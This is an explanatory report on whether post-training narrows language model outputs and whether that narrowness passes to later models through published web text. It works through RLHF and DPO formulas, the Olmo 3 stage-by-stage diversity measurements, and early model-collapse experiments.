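# Does the narrowing caused by post-training pass to later language models through their training data?

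## What is the question, and what does one need to know to follow it?

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, learn to write by predicting text. Their developers then train them a second time, so that they answer requests instead of continuing them. As a side effect, this second round, called post-training, makes the answers vary less, rely more on stock phrases and cover a narrower range of opinions. People publish many of these answers on the web, and developers gather web text to train the next models. It is still an open question whether later models pick up this narrowness from that text, and whether it fades or builds up from one model to the next.

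Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, fifty times each. The largest cluster of answers compared time to a river, and a smaller one compared it to a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, later collected 750 answers from 15 more recent models. They found a river in 80.5% of these, and in 90.2% of 2,150 answers that Jiang's team had shared with them. This is an extreme example, because time is an unusually narrow topic, on some measures the least varied of the twelve they tried.

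Suppose a blogger asks an assistant for an opening line about time and publishes its suggestion, which compares time to a river. A crawler, a program that copies web pages in bulk, stores the post, and a later model trains on it. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of the English-language pages it sampled from a July 2026 web archive. If the later model also compares time to a river, it may have picked up the habit from the earlier model, or from human writers, who made the comparison long before any computer did.

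### From raw text to an assistant

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. It adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behavior, so that the model can predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a document from the text before it. Developers call the result a base model, as does *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). A base model continues text, and it may treat an instruction as a passage to complete, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) illustrates with a small open model.

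Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The developer trains the base model on instructions paired with example answers, so the model learns how to respond to a request.

Preference tuning then pushes the model towards answers that people like. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several answers to the same prompt, a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings, and further training changes the language model so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model's weights directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The rankings compare individual answers and don't measure how varied a hundred answers would be. The choice of raters can also affect the opinions an assistant expresses, and *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists a narrow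 population of raters among the limits of RLHF.

Post-training is a small part of a language model's training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose data and intermediate versions are all public. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A "midtraining" stage then used 100 billion, and a stage for long documents used 50 or 100 billion. Post-training followed, with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on answers that can be checked. For the larger model, producing the base model took about 47 days and post-training took about nine. The midtraining data deliberately included instructions with answers, and worked reasoning of the kind assistants produce. A base model can therefore be trained on assistant-style text before post-training begins, even if the web contains none.

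To generate text, the finished model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one, appends it and repeats. This process is called sampling, and two settings control the draw. Temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities, and a value of 1 leaves them unchanged. Top-p keeps only the most probable tokens, whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. Jiang and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, so at each step the software dropped the least likely tokens, which together held roughly a tenth of the probability. Dropping these tokens can make published text less varied than the text the model could produce without that cutoff.

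### Mode collapse and model collapse

A mode is a peak in a distribution, such as the answer a model gives most often. Mode collapse happens when a model concentrates its output on a few such answers even though many would be acceptable. It can happen in a single model, without any training on text generated by a model.

*The Curse of Recursion* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2023) defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which each model in a series trains on data that its predecessors have polluted. Early on, the models lose the tail of the original distribution, meaning rare items such as unusual phrasings or minority views. Later, their output bears little resemblance to the original distribution and often has very small variance. Collapse does not require preference tuning. In the paper's simplest example, rare items disappear because a finite sample happens to miss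 them.

Shumailov and colleagues first called the effect "model dementia", then renamed it "model collapse" after mode collapse in generative adversarial networks, an older kind of generator trained to fool a second network. They expected a long chain of models to end up in a similar state. Usage has since become even looser. In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Under one of them, models lose or blur together the modes of the real data, which some researchers also call "mode collapse". Others refer to a vanishing tail, variance shrinking towards zero, or a rise in average prediction error.

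These differences change conclusions. In one experiment with an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One team counted that as collapse. Another defined collapse as error that grows without limit, so it took the same curve as evidence against collapse. Average error can also look acceptable while rare items disappear. So a finding that a series of models "avoids collapse" may have no bearing on whether stock phrases spread.

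### The loop, link by link

The question, then, is whether mode collapse in today's assistants narrows the models that come after them. For that to happen, the trait has to survive every link of a loop:

1. **Base model.** A developer pretrains a model, which roughly reproduces the mix of phrasings and views in its corpus, the body of text it trained on.
2. **Post-training.** The developer turns the base model into an assistant, and its answers concentrate on fewer options.
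3. **Output.** The assistant writes. Users' requests and the sampling settings determine which part of its range appears.
4. **Human selection.** People throw some answers away, ask again, edit, and publish what they like. Selection can narrow the text further, though a heavy edit can also put variety back.
5. **Corpus.** The published text joins human writing, old and new, and developers filter and weight the mixture. The fraction that models wrote is the synthetic share.
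6. **Next base model.** A new model trains on the mixture, and the loop starts again.

A generation is one pass through the loop. Shumailov and colleagues' paper shows a shorter loop, in which a model generates text and the next model is trained on it. The paper's diagram leaves out post-training and human selection, the steps where people's preferences come in.

Several writers have suspected that this narrowing already passes to later models. Jiang and colleagues found that models from different companies gave strikingly similar answers. They named contamination from synthetic data and shared data sources as possible causes, but tested neither. An undated web page, *Generative AI mode collapse*, claims more confidently that even models without RLHF end up imitating ChatGPT's narrowness, because so many people use ChatGPT to generate and rewrite text, often to build competing models. The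 claim comes from an informed observer, but the page gives no measurements to support it.

### Three traits, three outcomes

Reduced diversity means that an assistant uses only a few of the many answers that would do, as in the river example. Stock phrasing is repeated wording. When Jiang and colleagues asked for a description of some slim iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, made by different companies, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Narrowed opinions appear when an assistant gives much the same view on a contested question each time it is asked, even though a crowd of people would disagree. These traits can occur separately. A developer could find a stock phrase in a corpus with a simple search, but a slant of opinion is much harder to find.

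A trait is diluted if later models show it less than the model that wrote the text did, transmitted if they show it as much, and amplified if they show it more.

Suppose that human writers compare time to a river in 20% of their metaphors about time, and that an assistant built on their writing does so in 80%. If the assistant wrote a tenth of the time metaphors in the next corpus and humans wrote the rest, the river's share there is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%. A base model that copies this corpus faithfully will also use the river 26% of the time, which is a dilution of the assistant's 80% but still above the human 20%. If the developer then applies post-training that favors the river as strongly as before, the next assistant will use it somewhat more than 80% of the time, which is a mild amplification.

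A later assistant may be narrow because it inherited the trait from earlier models' text in its training data, or because its developer post-trained it in the same way as its predecessor. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compared two generations of models and found that the newer instruction-tuned ones write with less varied grammar and vocabulary than the older ones, while the variety in English news text held steady. Both explanations fit this result equally well, so one has to look for inherited narrowing in the base model, before its own post-training.

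In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue from experiments with metaphors that the narrowness is already latent in base models and that post-training reveals and magnifies it. Even so, the narrowness need not come from earlier models. A latent tendency to use river metaphors, for example, could come from human clichés, from text written by earlier assistants, or from both. The cleanest test would compare base models that differ only in whether their training data included assistant text.

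### How to put a number on diversity

Most diversity measures take a batch of texts and return a single number. For example, one batch of four answers might contain "time is a river" three times and "time is a thief" once. Another might contain "time is a river", "time is a thief", "time is a candle" and "time is a train".

- **Distinct n-grams.** An n-gram is a run of n words, and the measure divides the number of different runs by the total number. The first batch has 12 word pairs, of which four are different, giving 0.33. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) adds up this ratio for runs of one to four words, so its scores can exceed 1.
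- **Self-BLEU.** BLEU is a score for overlapping wording, borrowed from machine translation. Self-BLEU compares each answer with all the others and averages the results, so, as *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) explains, a lower score means more diversity.
- **Embedding distance.** An embedding model turns each text into a point in space, with similar meanings close together, and the measure averages the distance between pairs. "Time is a river" and "the hours flow like a stream" share only the word "a", yet their points should lie near each other.
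- **Entropy.** With pᵢ as the share of answer i, entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. It is zero when all answers are the same and highest when all are equally common. Raising e to this power gives an effective number of answers. For the first batch that is 1.75: a little less varied than two answers in equal use.
- **Vendi score.** Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, extend the effective number to answers that are partly alike. They build a table of similarities between all pairs, divide it by the number of answers, and take the exponential of the entropy of its eigenvalues. Two unrelated answers score 2 and two identical ones score 1. A river and a stream with a similarity of 0.8 score 1.38.

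| Measure | River, river, river, thief | River, thief, candle, train | More diverse means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct word pairs | 0.33 | 0.50 | higher |
| Self-BLEU (single words and pairs) | 0.93 | 0.71 | lower |
| Entropy (natural logarithm) | 0.56 | 1.39 | higher |
| Effective number | 1.75 | 4 | higher |

The choice of diversity measure matters. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* that distinct n-grams and Self-BLEU measure only surface variation. A model can therefore score well on them by rephrasing one idea. They also tested 21 embedding-based measures on three aspects of diversity: how many categories a set of texts covers, how evenly it covers them, and how different the categories are. Average pairwise distance, the most popular measure, did worse than several alternatives on all three.

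Similarity scores also need a baseline. In their re-check of the river answers, Schaeffer and colleagues noted that answers to unrelated prompts have a typical similarity of about 0.11. Answers to the same prompt that express different ideas have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 because they address the same request. A score of 0.7 is therefore weak evidence of repetition. Effective numbers also depend on which answers are counted. Across all 750 answers about time, the effective number of metaphors was 6.23, but 132 of those answers offered several metaphors to choose from. Among the 617 that gave only one, the effective number was 1.86.

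## How does post-training narrow what a model says?

Preference tuning can make a model almost always give the kind of answer that raters only slightly prefer. Supervised fine-tuning can narrow the answers just as much if the examples come from a few similar sources. Researchers disagree about which stage narrows them more, but the combined effect is what matters for later models.

### How a small preference becomes a large one

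For a given prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the model gives the answer y. RLHF looks for the probabilities that maximize

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

- r(y) is the reward, a score for how much raters like the answer.
- π₀(y) is the probability of the same answer under the reference model, which is the model as it stood before preference tuning, usually after SFT.
- The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the tuned model matches the reference model, and it grows as the two move apart.
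- β sets how heavily the developer penalizes that movement.

To find the best π, define a new distribution

π₁(y) = π₀(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for the reward gives r(y) = β log( π₁(y)/π₀(y) ) + β log Z. With that in place of r(y), π₀ cancels out of the objective, which becomes β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and π₁. The first term is a constant. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the maximum lies at π = π₁. The tuned probability is therefore proportional to the reference probability times exp(reward/β). DPO reaches the same optimum by another route.

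The reward comes from raters' choices. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that if a share p of raters prefers answer y to answer y′, then exp( r(y) − r(y′) ) = p/(1 − p). The odds between the two answers after tuning are then

π₁(y)/π₁(y′) = π₀(y)/π₀(y′) × ( p/(1 − p) )^(1/β)

This is Proposition 3.1 of *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), rewritten as odds. Tuning multiplies the odds of an answer by the last factor, g, called the boost.

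Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, and 60% of raters prefer the first. With β = 1, g is 1.5 and the tuned model gives the first answer 60% of the time, matching the raters. With β = 0.1, g is 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, and the tuned model gives the first answer 98.3% of the time. According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1.

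| Raters' preference | Tuned model, β = 1 | Tuned model, β = 0.1 | Tuned model, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 49 | 51 to 49 | 60 to 40 | 98 to 2 |
| 60 to 40 | 60 to 40 | 98.3 to 1.7 | practically always the first |
| 80 to 20 | 80 to 20 | 99.9999 to 0.0001 | practically always the first |

By the same arithmetic, raising the river metaphor's share from 20% to 80% multiplies its odds by 16. At β = 0.1, this requires only about 57% of raters to prefer the river.

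Slocum and colleagues extend the argument to synonyms, claiming that even if raters barely care which of two words a sentence uses, the tuned model should pick one of them nearly every time. This is too strong in general. When raters are exactly split, g is 1 and tuning doesn't change how often the model uses each word. When raters lean 51 to 49, the model's split is only 60 to 40 at β = 0.1, though at β = 0.01 it would pick one word nearly every time.

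Some sharpening is also useful. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the dataset that Slocum's team used, and much of that disagreement is probably noise. A model that follows the majority filters out rating mistakes, but the formula treats careless ratings and minority views the same way.

These figures describe the end point of training, and real runs may stop before they reach it, but the same kind of narrowing does appear in practice. Slocum's team trained a Mistral model with DPO and asked it for 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. The same name and gender for the doctor, and the same choice of relative, kept recurring. Sampling at a temperature of 1.4 made the stories more varied but also produced strings of nonsense.

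### Reward or penalty?

Slocum's team blames the KL penalty for the narrowing, even though the penalty is meant to keep the model close to its starting point. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead blames the reward term and argues that the penalty only counteracts the narrowing. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) support this second view in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, which shows that with no penalty at all, a 51 to 49 preference is enough to make the model give only the majority's answer.

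Slocum objects that a single number, β, controls both how close the text stays to what the reference model would write and how varied the answers are. A developer who lowers β so that the model can learn more from raters also makes the answers less varied. The two papers describe the same formula and disagree mainly about which part of it to change.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that KL-regularized training avoids mode collapse, in the sense that every answer the reference model could give keeps some probability. Training can still narrow what a model says, because a probability of 0.0001% meets that standard. Even a more likely answer can disappear during sampling. If a single token decides between two answers and one of them has a probability of 1.7%, sampling with a top-p of 0.9 removes that answer, so it never reaches the published text.

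*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen et al., 2026) shows that the target of KL-regularized reinforcement learning has a single peak by construction, according to the summary in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026). The formula shows how this can happen. At β = 0.05, if two answers start out equally likely and one has a reward 0.2 lower, that answer ends up with under 2% of the other's probability.

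### What raters like, and what the model already favored

Raters tend to prefer ordinary answers, a tendency called typicality bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports a finding by Zhang and colleagues (2025) that raters favor answers to which a base model gives a higher probability, even when the answers are equally correct.

Its effect follows from the same formula. Suppose the reward includes a small bonus for typical text, equal to a · log π₀(y). Among answers of equal quality, the tuned probability is then proportional to π₀(y) raised to the power 1 + a/β. If a = β, tuning squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, so three equally good opening lines with shares of 60%, 30% and 10% end up at about 78%, 20% and 2%.

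A more accurate reward model would reproduce the raters' taste more faithfully, so it would not reduce the narrowing. The handbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore describes mode collapse as a problem in the data as well as the algorithm.

Xiao and colleagues found a related bias that doesn't depend on raters' taste. Even with a perfect reward model, the tuned model keeps the reference model's skew, because π₀ remains in the formula. Suppose the reference model gives one answer 99% of the time and 60% of raters prefer the other. At β = 1, the raters' favorite rises only from 1% to 1.5%. In the limit, an answer that the reference model never gives stays at zero, however much people like it. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse. A lower β reduces the reference model's influence (at 0.1 the favorite reaches 37%) but also exaggerates the majority's preference,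 so adjusting β reduces one distortion but increases the other. Replacing the KL divergence with other measures from the same mathematical family doesn't remove the bias.

To see how often this might matter, the team drew pairs of answers from two small models and compared the answers' probabilities. Under the reference models, one answer was usually far more probable than the other, while the reward models' preferences were much more even. Part of the gap may come from length, since every extra token lowers the probability of an exact text. That weakens the result as evidence about opinions, because a model can express one view in thousands of wordings, and a low probability for one long answer doesn't mean a low probability for the view.

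Preference collapse still matters for what later models inherit, because preference tuning will not by default correct a skew that a base model picked up from its training data. If raters lean the same way, tuning will amplify the skew.

### Where the narrowing happens

Karouzos and colleagues measured the loss after each stage of post-training. They compared 13 of the public versions of Olmo 3, each with 7 billion parameters, along three lines that lead back to the same base model:

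- For the Think line, Olmo 3's developers fine-tuned the base model on about 2.3 million worked answers from only two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO followed, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.
- For the Instruct line, they took the fine-tuned Think model and fine-tuned it again, on about 2.2 million examples from a wider set of sources that included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. DPO and reinforcement learning followed here too.
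- For the RL-Zero line, they applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with no SFT or DPO.

The 15 tasks covered summaries, code, math, instructions, stories, common misconceptions and contested topics. For each prompt, the team sampled 16 answers at a temperature of 0.6 and measured their diversity in four ways: the count of distinct n-grams, corrected for length; the average embedding distance; the Vendi score; and a score from a classifier that judges whether two answers imply or contradict each other.

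The table shows the change in embedding distance at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think and Instruct models went through the same kinds of training and ended up about equally narrow, but they lost their diversity at different stages. The Think model lost nearly all of it during SFT, which left little for DPO to remove. The Instruct model still had some diversity after SFT, and DPO then reduced it by 23 points.

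The Think line probably lost diversity because its SFT examples came from two teachers. If the examples resemble one another, the model's answers will too. The Instruct model fits this explanation. Its second round of SFT started from the narrowed Think model but used broader data, which restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity. So narrowing is partly reversible, at least at this stage.

The study can't fully separate the effects of data from those of method. The two lines also differ in format and starting point, and all the models belong to one family. So Karouzos and colleagues write that where the collapse occurs varies with the data, not that the data alone cause it.

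RL-Zero's 93% can be consistent with the formula even though its reinforcement learning had no KL penalty. Without a penalty, the best policy should give only the answers with the highest reward, but an automatic checker gives every correct answer the same reward, so the objective doesn't favor one correct answer over another. The runs may also have stopped well short of the optimum. RL-Zero's variety came with lower quality, as its versions solved 50 to 61% of a set of grade-school math problems, compared with 93% for Think. An automatic checker also doesn't guarantee variety, since reinforcement learning on the same problems in the Instruct line removed 37% of the base model's diversity.

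The Think models reason at length before they answer, and the team tested whether this causes the narrowness by suppressing the reasoning. They concluded that diversity did not recover, so the narrowing must lie in the weights. This conclusion holds on most tasks other than summarization, where the results are less clear. On one set of Reddit posts, suppressing the reasoning doubled the embedding distance from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The summaries also got much worse, so some of that variety may be error.

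### Varied words, similar meanings

In both supervised lines, answers became more alike in meaning, while their wording mostly stayed as varied. The average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 effective answers out of 16 to about 1.8, but the score for distinct n-grams held steady or rose on many tasks. For stories, it rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the Think model, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The tuned models wrote similar stories in different words. Part of the rise in distinct n-grams may be because base models tend to get stuck repeating the same few sentences, which lowers their score.

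Text with many distinct n-grams can still contain long repeated passages. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) drew 100 answers to each of 80 prompts from base models and from models tuned with RLHF, adjusting the sampling so that both kinds of model had similar n-gram diversity. Even so, for a typical prompt, the tuned model's most common run of ten words appeared in 60% of its answers, and a quarter of the answers shared a run of 25 words, roughly a sentence. The repeated passages appeared in the same order from answer to answer, with more varied text between them.

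Li and colleagues suggest that such fixed points help a model plan a long answer, because it can rely on what it will write later. If so, coherence requires some repetition. The tuned models in this comparison had also been through SFT, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

### Removing mistakes or losing good answers?

A base model's answers vary partly because many of them are wrong, and losing that variety does no harm. On six tasks with checkable results, Karouzos and colleagues compared the fall in diversity among all answers with the fall among correct ones. When they counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained for following instructions, 57 to 64% for math, 38% for one set of coding problems and under 10% for another.

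Narrowing reduces the benefit of repeated sampling. On the grade-school math problems, taking a majority vote among 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points. It raised the Think model's by only 0.4 points, partly because that model was already at 93% and partly because its 16 answers were nearly identical.

Most of the text that people publish can't be automatically marked right or wrong. For stories, post-training improved individual answers but made them more alike. An AI judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but the effective number of answers fell from 6.9 to 2.6.

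Some of the steepest losses of diversity came on questions where a range of answers matters. The Think model lost 78% on PRISM, a set of conversations that includes contested topics, and 79% on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. The only other loss that large was on a set of news summaries. On TruthfulQA, 8.6% of the Think model's answers were correct, compared with 10% of the base model's, so the model had not converged on the truth. Majority voting lowered the score further, because the most common answer was often the misconception.

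Embedding distance can't show whether any views have disappeared from the PRISM answers, or which ones. On the logical measure, the Think model's answers still contradicted one another on balance, while the Instruct model's no longer did. The team could not tell whether those contradictions reflected several viewpoints or plain inconsistency. Surveys of model opinions, covered in a later section, test more directly whether views have disappeared.

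### Randomness and creativity

Narrowing is a failure on tasks that require variety. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four post-trained versions, at two sizes. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the base model came fairly close to an even spread. The post-trained versions strongly favored 7, and Meta's own assistant gave it most of the time. Seven was already the base model's most frequent answer, and it is a common human choice too, so post-training seems to have strengthened an existing tendency.

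They also had the models play hide-and-seek against a program that knew their probabilities and searched the most likely spot. The score was the percentage of games won minus the percentage lost, so a player who hides at random would score about 71. The larger base model scored 51.0. Of the versions trained with the Tulu 3 recipe, the SFT model scored 6.2, the DPO model −30.2, and the model from the full recipe −33.6. SFT and DPO each lowered the score substantially, and reinforcement learning lowered it only a little further.

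West and Potts held contests in which people compared short poems on four everyday topics. The base model wrote the most original poem in every contest but never the most pleasant one. Raters' overall preference correlated with pleasantness (a rank correlation of 0.34) but not with originality (−0.08). The sample is small, at 15 poems per contest. But if the raters who supply preference data have similar tastes, preference tuning will reward pleasant, conventional verse, as typicality bias would predict.

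### Is RLHF to blame?

The argument over RLHF began with an early forum post, *Mysteries of mode collapse*, which described how OpenAI's text-davinci-002 put strangely high probability on particular answers. When asked for a random integer up to 100, for example, the model strongly favored 97. The author suspected that RLHF was the cause, but OpenAI later disclosed that it had fine-tuned this model on highly rated samples without using RLHF.

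The AI safety company Conjecture's post *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* then tried the prompts on text-davinci-003, which had been trained with RLHF. The fixation on 97 was gone. Across a handful of prompts, the base model was not consistently the least certain. The post argued that RLHF's KL penalty keeps a model close to its starting point, while ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty.

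This is a fair objection to blaming RLHF alone, but weak evidence that RLHF is harmless. The test used few prompts and mainly measured uncertainty about the next token. The post later noted that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 showed lower entropy after RLHF. One commenter found that the RLHF model's poems were far more alike than those of text-davinci-002. He added that a model can have many options for each word and still end every story with a wedding party. The Olmo 3 results support his point, since the wording varied but the meanings were similar.

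The two methods also overlap. Fine-tuning on highly rated samples is a form of selection by preference, because people choose the samples that the model learns to imitate.

Later studies still disagree about which stage of post-training narrows output. Liu found that SFT preserves diversity and DPO reduces it, according to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026). After preference tuning, 40 to 79% of TruthfulQA questions produced answers that all meant the same thing. The same paper describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story pattern involving a character called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. The Olmo 3 comparison offers the best way to reconcile these results. Narrow examples reduce variety during SFT, and when the examples are broad enough to leave some variety, DPO removes much of it.

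Shypula, Li and colleagues question how to count the loss of diversity. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025), they measure diversity and quality together, so a bad answer adds nothing, however unusual it is. As Karouzos's team summarizes their result, preference-tuned models give more diverse high-quality answers. This can happen even when a model's range is narrower overall, because more of its attempts succeed. The result doesn't hold for every task or measure. On grade-school math, the base model had about 1.7 effective answers among its correct ones, and the tuned models had 1.3 to 1.6.

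This objection matters for the loop because people mostly publish answers they consider good. A base model's failures would rarely have reached the web, so the raw loss of 62% probably overstates how much variety post-training removes from published text. The relevant measure is the narrowing among acceptable answers, which is smaller on some tasks and still large on others.

Not every tuned model varies too little. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compares the spread of models' answers with a target distribution and finds that some models are more varied than the target on some datasets. A model can therefore vary less than its base model but still vary at least as much as the people it is supposed to resemble.

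The model may also still contain some of the lost range. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that, on opinion questions, Meister and colleagues (2025) got closer to the true distribution by asking a model to describe it than by collecting the model's answers one at a time. But people mostly ask an assistant for an answer rather than a distribution, so the narrow samples end up on the web.

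### What this means for inheritance

A later model that trains on an assistant's text can inherit the effects of every training stage that shaped that text. If SFT multiplies the odds of a phrase by four and preference tuning does so again, the phrase enters the next corpus with 16 times its original odds. Readers can't tell from the published text how much each stage contributed. A developer who dropped RLHF but fine-tuned on the output of two teachers could still publish text as narrow as the Think model's.

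SFT can also pass habits directly from one model to another. The Think model's teachers were themselves post-trained, so it could learn their habits from the SFT data, even if their outputs never reached the web or a pretraining corpus.

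## What is lost when models train on model text, even without preference tuning?

Language models trained on text from earlier models can lose variety even without preference tuning. Each model trains on a finite sample of that text, learns it imperfectly, and generates new text with settings that favor likely words. Any narrowing from preference tuning adds to these losses.

### Loss by chance

Suppose a model reproduces every item in its corpus at its original frequency. An item then disappears only if it is missing from the sample used to train the next model. For an item with frequency p and a sample of n items, the probability that this happens is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np). With p = 1/1000 and n = 1000, the probability is about 37%.

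The expected number of times the item appears is np. An item expected three times is missing from 5% of samples, and one expected ten times is missing from about one sample in 22,000. If each model's text fully replaces the previous corpus, the loss is permanent, because even a model that perfectly matches a corpus without the item never produces it.

Gini diversity, 1 − Σ pᵢ², is the probability that two random draws give different items, and its decline measures the overall loss. Under full replacement with a sample of n items, its expected value is multiplied by 1 − 1/n each generation. Two draws from the sample pick the same copy with probability 1/n, and otherwise they are as likely to differ as two draws from the distribution the sample came from. Expected diversity therefore takes about 693 generations to halve when n is 1,000, and about 693,000 when n is one million.

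Schaeffer and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on the meanings of model collapse, similarly argue that the number of generations before total collapse, when only one item is left, grows with the size of the dataset. Public text runs to about a quadrillion tokens, so they conclude that developers could train trillions of models before noticing anything. That conclusion is too reassuring for any single topic, because the relevant sample size for time metaphors is the number of time metaphors in the corpus, which might be in the thousands. Even then, chance removes only metaphors that would have appeared a handful of times.

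Sampling also has no consistent direction, because an item's expected share in the next generation equals its current share. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, the *Nature* version of their work, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) show that if full replacement continues until one item is left, each item's chance of being the one left equals its original share. If 20% of human metaphors about time are rivers, the river has a 20% chance of becoming the only one. Separate series of models would drift in different directions, so sampling loss can't explain why assistants from different companies all favor the river.

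### Imperfect learning and cautious sampling

Real models don't reproduce their training text perfectly. A model may be too simple for its data. For example, a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks assigns high probability to the values between them, where there is little data. The training method may also favor some solutions over others, however much data there is. These errors can remove things that were in the text, and they can also add things, such as sentences no one would have written. If developers use similar architectures and methods, the errors can push many models in the same direction.

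Sampling at a temperature below 1 favors whatever is already common. At a temperature of T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the choice of one word determines which of three metaphors a model uses, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At T = 0.7, the metaphors appear in the output at 69%, 26% and 5%. If each new model trains only on the previous model's output, learns these shares perfectly and samples at the same temperature, the first metaphor reaches 98% in the fifth model's output, even though no rater ever preferred it. Typicality bias sharpens probabilities in the same way.

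Top-p sampling removes the tail outright. A top-p of 0.9 would reduce 100 equally likely words to 90 in the first generation's text, 81 in the second's, and eventually nine. All nine would then remain, because any eight of them would hold less than 90% of the probability.

In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) measured the effect of these settings. They fine-tuned SmolLM2, a small open model, on Wikipedia text, then had it write the second half of each passage from the first. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on these continuations and repeated the process up to generation 9, with no preference tuning. The diversity score in the table falls when a passage repeats itself, and Self-BLEU rises when passages resemble one another.

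| Sampling method | Diversity, generation 0 → 9 | Self-BLEU, generation 0 → 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified probabilities | 90.8 → 91.6 | 37.7 → 33.3 |
| Top 50 tokens only | 82.6 → 57.4 | 48.6 → 61.2 |
| Top-p of 0.95 | 87.4 → 47.4 | 42.4 → 60.9 |
| Temperature of 0.9 | 83.0 → 24.4 | 46.2 → 61.6 |
| Human text, for comparison | 88.8 | 42.9 |

Sampling at a temperature only slightly below 1 reduced the model's diversity score by about 70%, while unmodified sampling did not reduce it. But with GPT-2, an older model, unmodified sampling raised diversity from 94.9 to 99.8 while a score for similarity to human text fell from 90 to 7. That series of models drifted towards noise, so a high diversity score does not rule out a different kind of failure.

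### The early experiments

The experiment that made model collapse famous combined all of these errors. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model predict the 64 tokens after each block, and fine-tuned the next model on the predictions. They repeated this through a ninth generation and ran the whole experiment five times.

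They measured perplexity on real articles, where lower is better. A perplexity of 34 means the next token is about as hard to predict as a random pick from 34 equally likely tokens. Training on the human articles had lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. When later rounds included no human text, it rose by 20 to 28 points. When the team mixed in a random 10% of the original data at each generation, the increase was minor.

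Later generations produced more passages that the first model rated as highly likely, along with some that it would almost never have produced. By generation 9, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

Shumailov's team generated this text with beam search, which tracks several continuations at once and keeps the most probable. Drayson and colleagues found that beam search gave repetitive text even at generation 0, and they dropped it from their later experiments because the resulting collapse was unrealistic. So the *Nature* result probably overstates how fast ordinary sampled text would narrow. Repetition doesn't fully explain the result, though, because the models did even worse when Shumailov's team penalized repeats.

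Schaeffer and colleagues object to how the team interpreted its results. In the 2023 version of the experiment, perplexity rose at first, then fell back and levelled off at 12.5 to 50% above the first model's, which is too small a rise to show that the model became useless. The team also proved that a bell curve repeatedly refitted to its own samples ends up arbitrarily far from the original. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this distance grows without limit because the curve's average drifts, not because the curve loses variance, although it does that too.

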